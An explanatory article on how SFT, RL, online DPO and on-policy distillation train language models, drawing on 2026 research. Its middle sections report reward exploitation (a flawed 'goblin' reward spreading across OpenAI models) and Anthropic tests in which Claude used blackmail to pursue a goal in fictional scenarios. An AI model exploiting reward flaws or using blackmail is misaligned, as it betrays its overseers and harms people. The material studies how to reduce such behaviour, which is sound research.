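They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, both routes end at the same model. In the usual model of preferences, a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r is a response's reward. Suppose people prefer B to A three times out of four. The best-fitting reward model then gives B a reward that is log 3, or 1.10, higher than A's. If RL maximises the average reward plus the entropy of the model's responses, its optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so B ends up three times as probable as A. The offline route uses each response's log-probability as its reward, and the best fit again makes B three times as probable as A. The proof assumes exact optimisation, and it assumes that reward models and language models can represent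 the same set of reward functions.

To find out how this theory fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so a difference between optimisers couldn't explain the result. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models clearly did better. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same human judgements as that model.

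Extra computation doesn't seem to explain online training's advantage. It performed better with the same number of gradient steps, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. A further online round also improved results when a single model wrote every summary in the preference data, so the gain didn't depend on unusually varied data.

### Checking is often simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues think this is because a rule for judging responses is often simpler than a rule for writing them. In their example of a maze, checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while writing one requires choosing the right turn at every point. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a limited set of judgements may be enough to train a model to judge responses well, but not to write them well. RL then uses computation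 to find responses that the judging model scores highly. In effect, RL searches only among models that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all models.

A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the language model. Reward models that scored a whole summary at once also predicted preferences outside their training data better than models that computed the score from token log-probabilities, as DPO does.

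If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when checking a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1%. They then rewarded summaries by ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how closely the words match a reference summary. To check summaries for this reward, a model must have learned the reference text, in which case it can also write it. Online training did not improve the scores, although they had not reached a ceiling, since a second pass of offline DPO raised them slightly.

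Both predictions came true, but each test changed more than the difficulty of checking. Human judgements were replaced with GPT-4o's or with a formula, and very short summaries may leave less room for any method to help. The explanation also implies that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited data. The advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as more of the available data was used. Swamy and colleagues interpret this to mean that the dataset is still far too small to identify a good writer.

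Sampling from the model without checking the samples brings no such benefit. One variant of SPIN trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own samples, however good those samples are. Swamy and colleagues prove that its expected update equals the SFT update, because penalizing every sample equally has no effect on the update on average.

The puzzle mostly disappears when a program checks the answers, because a unit test isn't derived from the demonstrations and so its results add information. In the toy case, the demonstrations contain only C, while a checker also shows that B is correct and A is incorrect.

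### What happens when the signal is wrong

Mistakes in demonstrations and mistakes in rewards have different effects. If one of the ten people in the earlier example demonstrates A by mistake, SFT gives A a probability of 0.1. If a grader correctly gives B and C a reward of 1 but mistakenly gives A 1.1, the optimum of plain RL puts all the probability on A, so a reward only 0.1 higher produces a model that is always wrong. A KL penalty with β = 0.5 would limit A's probability to 0.74, which is still slightly above its starting value of 0.70.

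OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an error in released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest. OpenAI meant the reward for this personality to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same problem.

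OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. SFT may then have carried the habit into GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse model outputs as demonstrations, and OpenAI found many examples with the two words in GPT-5.5's SFT data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, though OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the SFT data from other causes. A search for one odd word was enough to reveal this fault, whereas a reward that slightly favoured flattery would be harder to notice.

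Demonstrations can also fail by leaving something out. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from using unethical means, such as blackmail, to pursue a strong goal in fictional tests. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

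The team then generated new demonstrations with extra instructions, for example to think about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined every time, but it explained its values more often. The best version of these demonstrations reduced the rate to about 3%. The difference remained when the datasets had the same number of transcripts.

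A smaller dataset, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, had an even larger effect for its size. It reduced the rate to about 1% after Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. With the original responses, the rate was 19%. A developer who checked only whether the advice was acceptable might have seen little difference between the two versions.

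Using a reward to choose the demonstrations didn't solve the problem. When Kutasov and colleagues selected transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model, the results were worse than when they required only that the assistant decline. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of good behaviour in such situations.

### Is SFT the safer way to teach values?

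*The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that developers should stop using RL to teach values. Its reason is that an RL learner will find and exploit any flaw in the rater that earns it an undeserved score. The problem gets worse as models improve, because nobody can build a rater much more capable than the most capable learner. Training on examples gives the model no rater to exploit. If 99% of the examples are good and 1% are bad, the post predicts about 99% good behaviour, since "the distribution you train on is the distribution you get". The post favours including the examples in pretraining, but the argument also applies to SFT, which uses the same loss.

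The claim about distributions is true of the optimum of SFT, for prompts like those in the dataset, but it predicts what a model will actually do much less reliably. All of Anthropic's first 10,000 transcripts showed good behaviour, yet the model still behaved badly in 15% of similar tests. The post acknowledges that behaviour may change outside the training distribution, but users constantly send prompts that no dataset contains.

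What a model learns from demonstrations also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values. A commenter on the forum post added that a small amount of maliciously designed data can influence a model far out of proportion to its share of the dataset.

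The post argues that occasional bad behaviour would be tolerable because several AIs can check one another. If each behaves well 90% of the time and they fail independently, a majority of three will behave well 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. But copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because a prompt that reliably makes the model misbehave will affect most of the copies at once.

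The same commenter objected to the post's picture of RL, arguing that the training program reinforces good behaviour the model has already produced. In the commenter's view, the model doesn't see the reward and by default doesn't look for ways to increase it, though a sufficiently capable model might learn to. The policy gradient supports the commenter's description of a single training step, because a flaw in the reward has no effect until the model samples a response that benefits from it.

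But this doesn't make RL safe. A long RL run can make a response common even if the model almost never gave it at the start, because training on other responses changes the same parameters. A model's existing behaviour may also be bad. The post's author replied that models learn from human text, which contains plenty of deceit and self-interest that RL could reinforce. The goblins also spread to conversations where nobody had rewarded them.

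Another commenter pointed out that if the most capable models need RL to acquire their abilities, avoiding RL means not building them. Values learned from demonstrations would then have to survive any later RL. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with RL, and the versions that had better alignment data beforehand remained better aligned. But the RL in that test was aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether the values would survive long training on other tasks, such as programming tasks with exploitable tests.

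Kutasov and colleagues also report that RL on the same prompts, with well-designed rewards, had similar effects to SFT. This suggests that the choice of situations and the quality of the signal matter at least as much as the choice of method. Anthropic combines SFT and RL with training on documents about Claude's principles, and finds that each reduces bad behaviour further. The strongest argument for SFT here is probably the modest one that developers can read the demonstrations before training, whereas they discover many flaws in a reward only after the model has begun to exploit them.

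### SFT first, then RL, or both at once

Most developers who combine SFT and RL start with SFT, which makes good responses common enough to appear during RL. Several research teams have tried to merge the two stages, so that the model learns from demonstrations and its own attempts at the same time. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compared five merged methods with SFT followed by RL. All used the same 46,000 mathematics problems, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over six sets of mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five for Llama-3.1-8B.

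| Method | How it combines demonstrations and RL | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | adds demonstrations to GRPO's groups of samples | 50.1% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT | alternates RL with SFT on problems the model fails | 48.8% | 15.6% |
| SRFT | uses both losses in each batch, with weights based on entropy | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| Prefix-RFT | starts a response with part of a demonstration and lets the model finish it | 51.8% | 17.0% |
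| HPT | uses SFT if every sample fails and GRPO otherwise | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| SFT only | – | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | one after the other | 57.0% | 43.7% |

The mixed methods had looked better in earlier papers because the SFT baselines in those papers scored too low. Limozin and colleagues found two software bugs. Training programs often split a large batch into parts and add up the gradients, but one configuration of DeepSpeed, a widely used library, passed on only the first part's gradient. The second bug averaged the loss within each part before averaging across parts, so tokens in parts with few tokens got too much weight. Fixing both bugs raised one SFT model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the SFT results. SRFT's SFT baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the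 other teams used.

Running SFT first also lets RL start from a model that earns more reward. When RL began, the Qwen model was already earning more than 80% of the possible reward and the Llama model about 60%. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the Llama model never passed 30% in 500 steps. After SFT, 50 RL steps at a higher learning rate brought Qwen to 55.6%. SFT and those 50 steps together took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

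The comparison is imperfect because most of the scores for the mixed methods come from their developers' own papers, some of which used a different prompt format for Llama. SRFT also did better than the sequence on tests of science and general knowledge, scoring 62.5% compared with 59.9%. A mixed stage might still help after a proper SFT stage, but none of these papers tested this.

Methods like Prefix-RFT seem the most promising for that, because they deal directly with rare responses. Suppose the toy model writes the first half of C with probability 0.1 and then the second half with probability 0.1. Given the first half, it has a 57% chance of completing C at least once in eight attempts, compared with 7.7% from scratch. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a version that applies the SFT loss to the supplied part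 and the RL loss to the part that the model writes.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student learns by SFT from text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines compares this to a chess coach who grades each of the player's own moves.

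For each token, the training program computes

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

and then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. The student's tokens become more likely where the teacher gives them a higher probability than the student does, and less likely where it gives them a lower one. This reduces the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher at each position. The teacher never has to write anything, because one pass over the student's text yields all the probabilities.

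In the toy case, suppose that a teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and treat each response as a single token. The average changes in the logits for a step of size 1 are:

| Update | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's responses | −0.60 | +0.31 | +0.29 |
| On-policy distillation | −0.58 | +0.53 | +0.05 |
| RL with rewards of 0 and 1 | −0.21 | +0.20 | +0.01 |

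On-policy distillation pushes C's logit up more than six times as hard as RL does, because the teacher gives C a much higher probability than the student does. The push is still far weaker than in SFT, since the student rarely samples C. Both forms of distillation stop when the student matches the teacher, so the student ends up with the teacher's 10% error rate. Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" only in the sense that a good score always means the behaviour is likely under the teacher, so the student can still learn all of the teacher's faults.

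Longer responses show the benefit of scoring each token. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, but gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty because it followed predictably from that reasoning. RL with one reward per response couldn't have distinguished those phrases from the final answer.

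A second argument for training the student on its own text comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), which notes that training on fixed teacher text suffers from exposure bias, meaning the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. This matters most in long tasks, where one early error can affect everything after it.

On-policy distillation reportedly needs much less computation than RL or further SFT. In figures from the Qwen team, quoted by Thinking Machines, a model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. RL raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines started from its own SFT model, which had trained on 400,000 prompts and scored 60%, and used on-policy distillation to reach 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. It estimated that reaching 70%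 through further SFT would need 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the teacher's text had to be generated first. It extrapolated this estimate from the earlier SFT results and didn't carry out the longer run. None of these figures include the computation used to produce the teacher, which may itself have needed a lot of RL.

A small experiment in the blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* suggests that a student can avoid some of its teacher's weaknesses. The task was to fix a bug while changing as little of the code as possible. On new kinds of bug, a model trained with SFT scored 0.450 on a measure of unnecessary changes, and one trained with RL scored 0.063. The student distilled from the RL model scored 0.055. The student distilled from the SFT model scored 0.059, far better than its teacher, and also did slightly better on a general programming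 test (29.7% compared with 28.6%). The post attributes this to training on the student's own text. However, distillation reduced the entropy of the model's responses much more sharply than RL did, which is a drawback if the developer needs variety.

A larger comparison, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), tested ways to combine several specialist teachers that started from the same model. Across four models and eleven benchmarks, on-policy distillation and SFT were nearly equal in accuracy, but on-policy distillation took 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU hours. The paper also revisited four published comparisons. Most of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation went away when SFT used only the teachers' correct responses and had its own well-chosen settings.

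This conflicts with the savings that Thinking Machines reports, but Thinking Machines estimated the compute needed to reach a higher score with a general teacher, while the other paper compared complete runs that ended at about the same accuracy. Joshi and colleagues, studying forgetting, and Limozin and colleagues, studying mixed losses, encountered the same problem with poorly tuned SFT. A developer should therefore be wary of any large advantage over SFT unless the SFT run was tuned as carefully as the method it is compared with.

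### What developers reported using in 2026

Several technical reports from 2026 describe the same final stage of training. The developer trains separate specialist models, then combines them into one student by on-policy distillation. For each prompt, the specialist in that subject serves as the teacher.

| Report | Teachers | Details |
|---|---|---|
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) | 5 | covers programming, use of a terminal and general knowledge, among other areas |
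| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) | 12 | uses the teachers' full distributions, with no other objective |
| *Motif 3* (2026) | 7 | starts from a general SFT model and uses only the probability of each sampled token |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | 2 | one expert for reasoning and agent tasks, one for helpfulness, safety and conversation |

The developers wanted to improve some abilities without weakening others. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a see-saw effect from averaging the specialists' weights or running SFT on one subject after another, in which gains in one area can cause losses elsewhere. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* rejects SFT on the teachers' responses because of exposure bias. Only one teacher scores each sample, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation needed for scoring.

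Motif 3's developers switched off the automatic checkers for this last stage, so rewards play no direct part in it. They could have kept the checkers, since a training program called Miles can use the teacher's scores alone or add them to ordinary task rewards (LMSYS, 2026). According to *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 also used distillation to merge experts, and the final models never went through RL. The same post reports that for MiMo-V2-Flash, RL mostly produced the best teachers for mathematics and code, while self-distillation often worked better for creative writing, which is harder to score.

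*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that merging can fail to give the student some teachers' abilities when the teachers had different kinds of training. Its remedy starts from an average of the teachers' weights and gradually adds more of the teachers whose subjects lag behind. The student can also lose abilities that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that NVIDIA dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as one of the teachers.

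### Matching the method to the conditions

More than one of these conditions usually applies, and a developer can use the methods in sequence. For example, a developer with a few good demonstrations, a reliable checker and a model with a low pass rate might start with gentle SFT, continue with RL and test the model's other abilities throughout.

| Condition | Reasonable choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
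| Good demonstrations, but no reliable way to score responses | SFT | The model also learns from what the demonstrations leave out, such as the reasons for a decision |
| Reliable checker, and the model sometimes succeeds | RL, or repeated SFT on the model's own correct responses | Common correct methods may crowd out rare ones |
| Reliable checker, but a pass rate near zero | SFT on demonstrations, then RL | Without demonstrations, RL needs partial credit or practice on related, easier problems |
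| Learned or doubtful reward | SFT if good demonstrations exist; otherwise short RL runs with a KL penalty | Small scoring errors can grow, so someone should check which features the reward favours |
| Strong teacher with accessible token probabilities | SFT on the teacher's correct responses, then on-policy distillation if that falls short | The student may copy the teacher's mistakes and lose variety |
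| Need for varied answers | SFT on several good responses per prompt, or RL that gives rare correct answers extra reward | An ordinary KL penalty only keeps the original balance between answers |
| Other abilities to preserve | Training on the model's own responses, or SFT with a low learning rate and replay of older data | A good score on the new task doesn't reveal losses elsewhere |
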